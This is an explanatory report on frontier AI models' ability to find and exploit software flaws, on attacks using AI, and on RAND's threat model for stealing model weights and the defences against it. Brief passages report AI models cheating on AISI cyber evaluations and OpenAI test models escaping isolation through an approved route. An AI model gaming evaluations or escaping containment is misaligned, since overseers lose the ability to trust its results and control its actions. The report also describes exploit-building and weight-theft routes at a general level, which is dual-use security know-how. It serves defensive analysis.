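*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, use the model to find vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and ask the model to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong and runs the program to test it. It repeats this until it gives up or produces a report with a proof of concept. Many copies work at once on different files, starting with those the model has rated most likely to contain flaws, such as code that handles data from the internet. Another copy then checks whether each reported flaw is real and serious.

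Memory errors are easy to confirm because a standard tool can detect when a program accesses memory it shouldn't. Anthropic reported 112 Firefox flaws found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real.

Fuzzers look for crashes, so they miss logic errors that don't cause one, such as a login page that admits the wrong person. A model can detect these errors by comparing what the code does with what the programmer evidently intended. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and initially gave only to selected partners, found several programs in which an outsider could become an administrator without logging in. Because such flaws don't cause crashes, no tool can confirm them automatically, and checking them takes more work.

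Models also find memory errors that fuzzers miss. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, video software that researchers had fuzzed heavily. The flaw appeared only if a single frame contained more than 65,000 sections, and a frame of real video has only a handful. A fuzzer's random changes to a video file would almost never produce such a frame, but someone reading the code could see that a counter might outgrow the space set aside for it. Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to exploit.

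A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash the machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the total is a better guide to what a search costs.

### Thousands of findings and few patches

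Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to let software makers use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May.

Fixes came much more slowly. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the company's tally for open-source software on the same date, when it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches. In September, VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws, or 0.8% of all findings in Anthropic's ledger.

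Most of the delay came before the software's maintainers learned of the flaws. VulnCheck's percentages imply about 26,000 findings, of which roughly 2,500 had reached a maintainer. Anthropic pays outside specialists to check reports before it sends them, which takes time. But of the flaws that maintainers knew about, only 8% had a confirmed fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

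Organisations that fix their own systems seem to do better than an open-source project with two volunteers, which cannot fix flaws at the same pace. Mozilla's Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, according to the technology site devtake. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that the British government has used frontier models in two pilot schemes to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in its systems.

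Some security specialists doubt Anthropic's account. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic withholds them because most of the flaws have no patch. That is a good reason, but outsiders still cannot check the claims. In the one check Anthropic has published, its contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The sample was small, out of 26,000 reports, and Anthropic paid the reviewers.

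Google runs a similar programme, in which an agent called Big Sleep looks for flaws and another system, CodeMender, writes fixes. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* mentions both but doesn't give the number of flaws or the cost. In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found a flaw in the SQLite database (CVE-2025-6965) that only attackers had known about. Google's threat analysts had picked up signs that someone was preparing to use it, so the agent had clues to guide its search.

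### Building exploits

Schneier could be right about finding flaws, and Anthropic could also be right that Mythos Preview was a large advance, because the models differed most clearly in building exploits. Carlini and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a set of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code, and it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when they repeated the test. The test ran this part of Firefox alone, so a real attacker would also have had to escape the browser's sandbox.

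In tests on about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, and Opus 4.6 took control of none.

Results against whole operating systems varied with the defences. On FreeBSD, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw and built an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of a file server, with no human help after the first request. Several protections that normally stop this kind of exploit did not apply there. On Linux, the model found flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but it could not exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans. It also built nearly a dozen exploits that give an ordinary Linux user administrator access, usually by chaining two to four flaws. These matter on a training cluster, where many researchers have ordinary accounts and an intruder may have stolen one.

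The model also found a flaw in software that separates virtual machines. The flaw could let one customer write to the shared server's memory, but the model could not turn it into a working exploit either. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how many new exploits an attacker would gain.

How quickly a model writes exploits may matter as much as whether it succeeds. Professional testers told Anthropic that some of the exploits Mythos Preview wrote in hours would have taken them weeks, and BUSBY's developers had needed a median of 22 days to write an exploit. Known flaws were even easier for the model to exploit. From a list of 100 known Linux flaws, it picked 40 that looked exploitable and built working exploits for more than half of them.

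Later models have improved on this. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, gave two OpenAI models challenges that required finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top class, "Elite". Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty.

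OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can build working zero-day exploits for many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal. After early tests of Astra, the company said it could not rule out that rating.

### Completing an intrusion

An exploit gives access to one machine, but an intruder usually has to get through several. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a RAND trial, commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute, of whether AI helps people do this. RAND gave half of the 157 participants access to leading chatbots of 2025 and asked everyone to complete three chains of attack on practice systems. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people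 with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, and most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Refusals from the models slowed down half of the participants who had AI.

That result looked out of date a few months later, when Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using models publicly available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The human participants had been allowed eight hours. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process froze.

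The second study used newer models and had them act directly on the target instead of advising a person, so the comparison does not separate the effects of these two changes. One model also used progress that a different model had left behind on the practice system. This inflated its score, but a real intruder could exploit a partly cleaned-up system in the same way.

The institute (AISI) also builds larger practice networks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of them, The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. That network was weakly defended and had a built-in attack route. AISI then spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, and expected every model released in 2026 to fail against it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

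Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate Windows domains for corporate, management and research systems, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on the machines. The models started with no passwords and no deliberately planted way in, and had to obtain the credentials of the research domain's main administrator. AISI announced the results on 1 December.

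| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in 12 runs would have less than a 5% chance of happening if the true success rate were below about 78%, so luck does not explain the result. The models studied the network's protocols, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

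The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections for stored credentials. The software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. No security team was watching, so a model could work for 15 hours without anyone reacting to an alert. A mistake in the network's router also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as acknowledging that the models had unintentionally started from "a position of assumed compromise".

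That mistake makes the test a worse measure of breaking into a company and a better measure of what happens after a break-in. An attacker who has taken over a firewall starts from much the same position, and suspected Chinese spies have often used such devices. Mistakes in a test can also give a model an easier way to succeed, and AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

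Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or avoid a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks unaided. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* points out that the simulated network may have been better protected than many real ones.

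### What attackers have done with AI

The attacks that investigators have caught are less impressive than the test results. In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a script that bypassed the second login check in a popular open-source tool for managing computers, though the attacker still needed a valid password. The flaw was a logic error, an exception that a programmer had written into the check. Models find this kind of flaw more easily than fuzzers do.

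Google was highly confident that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. It based this on the script's textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code.

The criminals were planning a mass attack, which Google may have prevented by telling the tool's maker about the flaw. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, explains in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* that extortionists have to keep changing targets, which makes it hard to use a zero-day for long, so they do best by attacking many victims quickly. A spy agency has no such reason to hurry, so its AI-built exploits would be less likely to be discovered.

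As of September, Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Two months later, Google reported one that found and exploited flaws without a person involved. The system, exploit_agent, was on a server its operator had left exposed. It compared popular web programs before and after each patch to identify the flaw the patch had fixed, then wrote and launched an exploit. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) adds that the server also held data stolen from victims and that the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

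exploit_agent is an n-day machine, because it needs a patch to start from. Hultquist says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly still go after known flaws, only faster and on a larger scale. The attacks on PaperCut in August followed this pattern. Researchers had taken only a day to build working exploits with AI, and the attacker went on to target hundreds of organisations, according to OKDiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado*.

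AI also produces many exploits that do not work. After PHP's developers patched two flaws in the language, which many websites use, on 21 October, hundreds of useless exploits appeared online, and defenders had to test each one. Attackers' current agents also leave obvious traces. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects this to change, with sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks arriving within three to six months.

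Several things could explain why models have shown much more ability to find zero-days in tests than in the field. The strongest models refuse many requests and their makers watch for misuse, whereas AISI tested them without safeguards. Attackers may also have little need for new flaws while so many old ones remain unpatched. Investigators found both exploit_agent and the MONAI Label operation because someone left a server open, so they may be missing more careful operators.

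### Whether attackers or defenders gain

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain in the long run. They compare language models to fuzzers, which people once feared would mainly help attackers but software makers now routinely run on their own code. Makers can search a program before releasing it, so they can start earlier than attackers. The researchers accept that attackers could have the advantage for a while, especially if AI companies release strong models carelessly.

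Mass discovery also threatens secret stocks of exploits. The three old flaws that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, FreeBSD and FFmpeg had survived for 16 to 27 years, well beyond the average life of a flaw in BUSBY's collection. A model that can find flaws that went unnoticed for so long can presumably find some of the flaws governments hold. In the SQLite case, a model found a flaw that attackers already knew about, though this does not show that a government held it. Nobody outside those governments knows how many of their secret flaws a model would find.

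The opposing argument is that an attacker needs only one flaw, and that finding flaws has become faster than fixing them. Suppose a company's software has 100 exploitable flaws and an attacker's search has a 1% chance of finding each one. If the company has fixed 95 of them, the attacker's chance of finding at least one of the rest is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

If it has fixed only eight, about the same share as the confirmed fixes among the Glasswing flaws that maintainers knew about, the chance is

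1 − 0.99⁹² ≈ 60%

The attacker has the same model in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from patching. The 1% is invented, and a better model would raise it. At 10% per flaw, even the company that had fixed 95 would face a 41% chance. However, the company's own model missed the remaining five flaws, so an attacker with a similar model would probably miss most of them too.

Patches can also help attackers, who can use exploit_agent and similar tools to learn about a flaw from its fix. A thousand new patches protect the organisations that install them within hours, but each also creates an n-day that attackers can use against everyone else. Haigh therefore advises organisations to patch within hours instead of days.

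AI may also make lost exploits cheaper to replace. Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* argues that spyware companies will be able to find zero-days with fewer experts, and that new companies will enter the market. It cites the May exploit as a threat to logins across Google's products, but Google's own account concerns an open-source tool. The argument about cost does not depend on that case, but it does assume that AI will make phone exploits cheaper. The best evidence for that assumption is Anthropic's claim to have found ways to take control of smartphones through their firmware, but Anthropic has not published details.

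Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make an attack impossible from those that only make it tedious. A model can easily repeat a tedious step thousands of times, so defenders should rely less on defences that only add tedium.

### A developer with a stronger model than its attackers

An AI developer with the best model is unusually well placed to find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers exploit them. It can search its private inference and scheduling software, which outsiders cannot read unless they steal it, and it can change that code without waiting for anyone else. The search would be cheap for such a developer. At $20,000 per program, the figure for OpenBSD, searching 200 programs would cost $4 million, plus the cost of checking and fixing what the model found.

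A developer's lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download, may not last long. AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that these results do not predict how soon open models will match the larger jumps that came with Mythos Preview. The NCSC expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. A developer may have a longer lead if it keeps its best model to itself, but a rival state's laboratory may be doing the same.

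The lead is most useful for flaws that the developer can fix before it ends. Fixing internal code might take days. Fixing a server's management controller may take much longer, because the patch has to pass through several companies, as with MegaRAC. If the patch takes nine months and the lead is five, attackers will have four months in which their own models could find the flaw in an unpatched machine. A developer could start with the slowest repairs, even if other flaws look more urgent, or cut off network access to machines that it cannot patch in time.

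### When the attackers have the same model

Stealing the model would end the lead at once, and the thief could run it without its safeguards, as AISI did in its tests. A group that previously had to buy zero-days might then be able to find its own in the developer's software and in other software.

The thief would need AI servers to get results in days. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. At 1.87 seconds per token, the speed of the single Apple machine in *The Ingestion Tax*, a run of that length would take more than four years. This estimate is somewhat high because a model reads tokens faster than it writes them. A state would have AI servers, and a criminal group could rent them or use stolen cloud accounts.

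If a thief stole the model, the patches the developer had already installed would still help, because the model would mostly find flaws that those patches had fixed. It could still find some new ones, since separate runs of the same model find different flaws. The developer could keep searching with its own copy, but it would have to fix every important flaw, while the thief would need to find only one.

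A thief might not need to run the model, because a developer that uses AI to search for flaws builds up a list of unfixed ones. By VulnCheck's count, more than 23,000 of Anthropic's findings had not reached a maintainer by September 2026. Many may be minor or mistaken, and most would probably need further work to be useful in an attack. But an intruder could learn from the list where to look in some of the world's most important software, and the list is a far smaller file to copy than the model's weights.

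## What it takes to stop a state attacker: evidence from expert threat models

Nobody has published a test in which a state's best hackers attack a leading AI developer, so the closest substitute is expert judgement. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, its 2024 study of model theft, RAND collected the views of people who have worked on cyberattacks, defended against them or run security at AI companies.

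### Thirty-two experts and 38 routes

Nevo and his colleagues interviewed 32 experts for the study. Six were government security specialists, six came from the security industry, and 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Four more had previously worked at frontier AI organisations, and two specialised in insider threats.

The team listed 38 routes an attacker could take to the weights, including phishing, bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. It included a route if someone had used it in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts testified to cases that had left no public evidence. Outsiders cannot check such testimony, but only a few of the most advanced routes depend on it.

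### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades each operation by its "operational capacity" (OC), which combines staff, time, money and existing access. The figures are rough upper limits.

| Grade | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime groups, industrial spies and insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million |
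| OC4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

A disgruntled researcher with little money or hacking skill still falls into OC3, because the researcher already has access that an outsider would have to gain.

The top two grades describe individual operations, and the same state can run both kinds. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. The OC4 figure is plausible, since RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. A hundred OC4 operations at full budget would cost $1 billion, as much as a single OC5 operation. A developer therefore has to judge whether a state wants its model and, if so, whether it wants the model more than almost anything else it could steal.

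The budgets exclude whatever the attacker already owns, which matters a great deal for zero-days. At Crowdfense's price of $500,000 for a VMware escape, an OC3 group could afford only two exploits, and 50 would cost more than twice an OC4 operation's budget. An OC4 attacker with 50 zero-days must therefore have stockpiled them beforehand, bought much cheaper ones or obtained them without paying.

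### Four ways to run unauthorised code

One of the study's nine categories, "Running Unauthorized Code", covers the use of software flaws. The experts helped score each of its four routes from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for every grade of attacker.

| Route | What the attacker uses | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched flaws | N-days on systems that lack the patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
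| Reported but not fully patched flaws | Known flaws with no patch or an incomplete one | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Individual zero-days | Unknown flaws that the attacker finds or buys one at a time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale | A large supply of flaws that are not yet public | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

A state can get the large supply in the last row by requiring people to report flaws to it, as China does. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a capable attacker could also break into the systems researchers use to report flaws to software makers. Anthropic's backlog of unreported findings would be similarly valuable to an attacker.

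Each score is a rough estimate of how likely it is that one operation could use the route successfully against an average technology company with ordinary security. The scores are not exact probabilities, so a 4 does not mean an 80% chance. Success means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily stealing them. The 5s in the last column are therefore not a forecast that a state would defeat a well-defended developer.

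Patched flaws score at least as high as zero-days for every grade, which fits the breach statistics. But they matter much less at a developer that installs patches within hours, where an attacker has to rely more on the other three rows. The scores for individual zero-days rise most between OC2 and OC3, from 2 to 4. The scores for zero-days at scale make the same jump between OC3 and OC4. The experts therefore think a serious crime group may well have a zero-day, but a state is much more likely to have many.

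### Two zero-days or fifty

RAND argues that this difference in numbers changes what a defender has to do. Monitoring software and a few layers of defence may stop an attacker with two zero-days, but an attacker with 50 may be able to defeat each of them. Nevo likewise told Rodriguez and Harris that three layers work well against someone with one or two zero-days, but not against someone with 50 or 100.

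An attacker might need 50 exploits to get through three layers because each exploit usually works against only one product. An attacker with 50 is much more likely than one with two to have exploits for the products the target uses, and has spares if one fails. States have held such varied collections. According to a 2017 press report that RAND cites, leaked CIA files showed zero-days for phones, computers, routers and web browsers. States have also used several zero-days in one operation, as in Stuxnet, which used at least four.

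Suppose a developer protects its weights with three independent layers, and an attacker without a ready-made exploit can breach each layer one time in ten. The chance of breaching all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000

If the attacker already holds working exploits for two of the layers, only the third offers any resistance:

1 × 1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10

The risk is a hundred times higher, although the developer's defences are exactly the same.

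A slightly fuller example shows how the size of the stock matters. Suppose each layer depends on one of 100 products, and the attacker holds exploits for *n* of them, chosen without knowing which ones the developer uses. The chance of breaching a layer is then

*n*/100 + (1 − *n*/100) × 0.1

This comes to 11.8% for an attacker with two exploits and 55% for one with 50. The table shows the chance of breaching every layer, still assuming the layers are independent.

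| Layers | Attacker with 2 exploits | Attacker with 50 exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.16% | 17% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 9% |
| 8 | Under 0.001% | 0.8% |

This example uses invented inputs, but it helps explain why RAND asks for two independent layers against crime groups, four against ordinary state operations and eight against top-priority ones. Eight layers protect against the attacker with 50 exploits about as well as two layers protect against the attacker with two. Even eight may not be enough against an attacker with exploits for 90 of the 100 products, who would breach all eight almost half the time.

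### Why layers fail together

In practice, layers of defense are rarely independent. The firewall, the storage server and the monitoring system may all run Linux, so one kernel flaw could help an attacker compromise all three. They may also rely on the same login service or receive updates from the same supplier. An intruder who controls one layer can sometimes use it to disable another, for example by taking over a management server and turning off the security software it controls.

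A small weakness shared by every layer can account for most of the risk. If an administrator's account bypasses all three layers in the first example, and the attacker has a 1% chance of capturing it, the overall chance of a breach rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Adding a fourth layer that the same account could bypass would reduce this only to about 1.01%, while removing the account would bring it back to 0.1%.

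Attackers also choose where to attack, whereas the calculation treats a layer's weakness as a matter of chance. A state with a year to work can study the developer's systems, then look for flaws in the unusual products they use. It can also take a route that avoids the layers. RAND warns that strong security against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

People are the most obvious gap. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of a developer that lets 50 employees read the full weights and is 98% sure that each one won't leak them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The experts scored bribery at 4 for OC3 and OC4 and at 5 for OC5, so a state with 50 zero-days may still find it easier to recruit an employee.

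### Methods that only the attacker knows

A defender who has prepared for unknown flaws may still face an unknown kind of attack. Differential cryptanalysis is a well-documented example. To break a cipher, the attacker compares pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference affects the encrypted results. The method became public in the late 1980s and could break most ciphers of the time. It later emerged that IBM had discovered it by 1974 and the NSA had known of it even earlier. The NSA had secretly used it to strengthen the Data Encryption Standard cipher.

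For about 15 years, an agency that knew the method had an advantage against most other ciphers. A company could have installed every patch and still been exposed, because only a small group knew there was anything to fix. Several layers of encryption might not have helped either if the same method worked against all of them.

Nevo's other example is the electromagnetic radiation that computers give off, which can reveal the data they are processing. Public research on this began in 1985, about four decades after governments started exploiting it.

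Both cases are old, and far more people outside government study encryption now than in 1974, so a 15-year lead may be harder to keep.

Breaking a cryptographic method can also make malicious code look genuine. In 2012, researchers discovered a long-running operation that had forged a Microsoft-signed certificate by exploiting a weakness in MD5, an older hashing method. The attackers' code would have passed the signature check on any computer that trusted the certificate.

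### Five security levels

RAND matches each grade of attacker with a security level (SL). Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | What it should stop | Independent layers | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | – | Standard security products and habits |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals (OC2) | – | Good industry practice everywhere, without gaps |
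| SL3 | Crime groups and insiders (OC3) | 2 | Far fewer ways to reach the weights |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 4 | Critical protections in hardware, not just software |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 8 | Weights on an isolated network, except when serving users |

The definition of SL5 is more cautious than those of the four levels below it. A system at one of those levels "can likely thwart" the relevant attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

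The feasibility scores were one basis for assigning measures to levels. A defence against an attack route first appears at the lowest level whose attackers score more than 1 for that route. Under that rule, defences against individual zero-days start at SL2 and those against zero-days at scale start at SL3. The experts then adjusted the lists, partly because some measures work only in combination. The resulting lists are rough minimums, so a developer could implement every measure at SL4 and still have a gap that a state could use.

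In 2024, RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. It also thought that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined, capable state. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Some developers have committed to protecting weights from crime groups and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment. Developers also lack the classified intelligence that governments have about likely attackers.

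### Whether anything stops a top state effort

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo described an even wider range of views to Rodriguez and Harris, with some experts confident that standard good practice would stop any state.

He rejects that confidence because there are too many counterexamples. Intruders have broken into US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. Each victim may have failed to follow standard practice somewhere, but if organisations with so much money and expertise cannot follow it without a lapse, an AI developer should not count on doing so either.

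Nevo also thinks the pessimists overstate their case slightly, because states are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them. This argument is weaker. He names no examples, and a state that did get such a secret might never have admitted it. The argument shows that a top state effort can fail, but not that an AI company could make it fail, because a secret that a few officials keep in a safe is easier to protect than a model that answers millions of requests over the internet.

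Even if the pessimists are right about OC5, a developer could still benefit from stopping OC4. A state would then have to spend up to $1 billion instead of $10 million and use one of its few top-priority operations. It might decide that another target was worth more, or try to build an equally good model itself.

Experts' views on what it takes to stop a state attacker also seem to depend on their experience. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applied the same attacker grades to the theft of training techniques and other know-how. They consulted 20 experts, mostly at or around a workshop in May 2025. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protections, such as shielding rooms against stray signals, were worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential. The intelligence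 specialists may know of attacks that never became public, but they may overrate the methods of their own profession.

### How far to trust the scores

An average score can hide disagreement among experts. If half the experts score a route at 1 and the other half at 5, the average is 3, although nobody thinks 3 is right. Because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, the published scores are only approximate averages, which RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion.

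Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the 38 routes, so some scores may reflect the views of a few people. After the first round, the researchers showed the experts draft scores and asked for corrections. This is a reasonable way to catch mistakes, but it may have anchored the experts to the draft scores.

Zero-days at scale was one of the two attack routes the experts disagreed about most, and the argument about 50 exploits depends on it. The experts also disagreed more about states than about less capable attackers. The scores of 4 and 5 for states are therefore among the least certain in the table. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list individual zero-days as a route but not zero-days at scale, so their work does not resolve this uncertainty.

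The scores may be too low, for two reasons. Many of the national security experts said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public, so experts without access to secret information may underestimate what states can do. The study also mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly. The weights would be harder to protect if the developer's own government might raid its offices or pressure its staff.

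The scores also predate the AI models that now find and exploit flaws. In 2024, the experts gave an OC2 attacker, one skilled person with several weeks and $10,000, a score of only 2 for individual zero-days. Two years later, Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. Most of its findings were not ready-made exploits, and an OC2 attacker may not be able to get such a strong model without its safeguards. Defenders can also use AI to remove flaws first. Even so, the OC grades rank attackers mainly by money and staff, and AI lets a small group do work that used to require a larger one. A developer that planned in 2024 for crime groups with one or two zero-days may now have to plan for groups with many more.

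## Which defences still work when an exploit is unknown

A developer can limit what an attacker gains by exploiting a flaw the developer doesn't know about. Fast patching and scanners that recognise known attacks help only once someone has found the flaw or the malware, but isolation, exposing less software, narrow interfaces to the model weights and limits on outgoing traffic work without that knowledge. These last four defences still rely on barriers that can have unknown flaws too.

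### Patches, signatures and approved software

A patch removes one flaw after the software's maker has learned of it. Installing patches quickly stops attackers from using n-days (flaws that are already publicly known) and forces them to use zero-days or steal passwords. It also interrupts research, because updating a driver or a management controller often means restarting servers in the middle of a training run.

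Signature scanners compare files or network traffic with patterns from earlier attacks. They burden researchers very little, but new malware matches none of these patterns, and almost every antivirus program missed fast16.

A list of approved software blocks every program not on it, so it can stop a keylogger that no scanner has detected before. Anthropic (2026) includes such a list for all staff computers among the security plans it first published in October 2024. Researchers then have to wait for approval whenever they want a new tool. The list fails if an exploit runs the attacker's instructions inside an approved program, or if the attacker logs in and misuses one.

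### Isolation and smaller targets

Isolation separates a program that an attacker may control from whatever the attacker wants. Containers need the fewest computing resources, but they share the operating system's kernel, so one kernel flaw can defeat them. Virtual machines share less. An air gap, meaning no network connection at all, is the strictest and most inconvenient form of isolation. It still fails if someone carries malicious code across it. Stuxnet, for example, probably reached the computers at Natanz on USB drives.

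Isolation can also fail at a single weak point, as it did when OpenAI's test models escaped through their only approved route to outside software. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the redesign that followed. The company removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced permanent privileges and arranged its networks so that compromising one program or service should not be enough to reach the internet. It did not publish test results for the new design.

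Removing software also removes flaws that nobody has found yet. Thiergart argues that developers need to simplify their systems radically, because every added component gives attackers something else to exploit. However, researchers lose features and convenient tools, and some complicated components, such as the GPU driver, are indispensable.

### Safer languages and model formats

Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of the errors in which a program reads or writes outside its allotted memory. About half of the exploits in RAND's older collection relied on memory corruption, so these languages could remove a large class of flaws before anyone discovers them. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% in five years, mainly because programmers wrote new code in safer languages.

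Memory-safe languages would help an AI developer more at some layers than at others. A memory-safe video decoder would have prevented the vLLM flaw, but Ray would have accepted jobs without a login whatever language it was written in. Rewriting old code is slow, and GPU drivers and firmware contain a lot of it. A developer usually has to wait for its suppliers to rewrite it.

Using a model format that cannot carry instructions also removes the danger of a model file running malicious code when it is loaded. The best-known such format, safetensors, lists each array's name, type, shape and position, then stores the numbers. The loading program copies the numbers and doesn't need to run any code from the file. The security company Trail of Bits audited the format's software in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code.

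Switching formats takes researchers little effort unless they need an older model that exists only as a pickle file. Someone then has to open that file to convert it, preferably on an isolated machine. The new format also does not protect against program files in the same folder, which caused the problem in Docker Model Runner, and it cannot show whether someone altered the weights before saving them.

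### Signed builds and delayed updates

A signature on a package shows which key or build system approved it, which stops an outsider from swapping the file later. It did not help in LiteLLM's second compromise, in October 2026, because the attacker got the project's own pipeline to sign the malicious version. A provenance record also shows which source code the pipeline used. A user who checked the record against the official repository could have noticed that the source was a copy whose name differed by one hyphen. Anthropic's 2024 plans call for these records on software packages.

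Reproducible builds require separate machines to produce identical files from the same source code, which would expose a tampered build server like the one at SolarWinds. Programmers first have to remove everything that varies between builds, such as timestamps. The method fails if the source code itself is malicious or every machine uses the same doctored compiler.

Delaying package updates is a simpler defence. The malicious LiteLLM versions were available on PyPI for less than two hours, and the fake torchtriton package for up to five days. A company that waited seven days before installing any new release would have avoided these releases. It would still have installed SolarWinds' infected update, which went undetected for about eight months.

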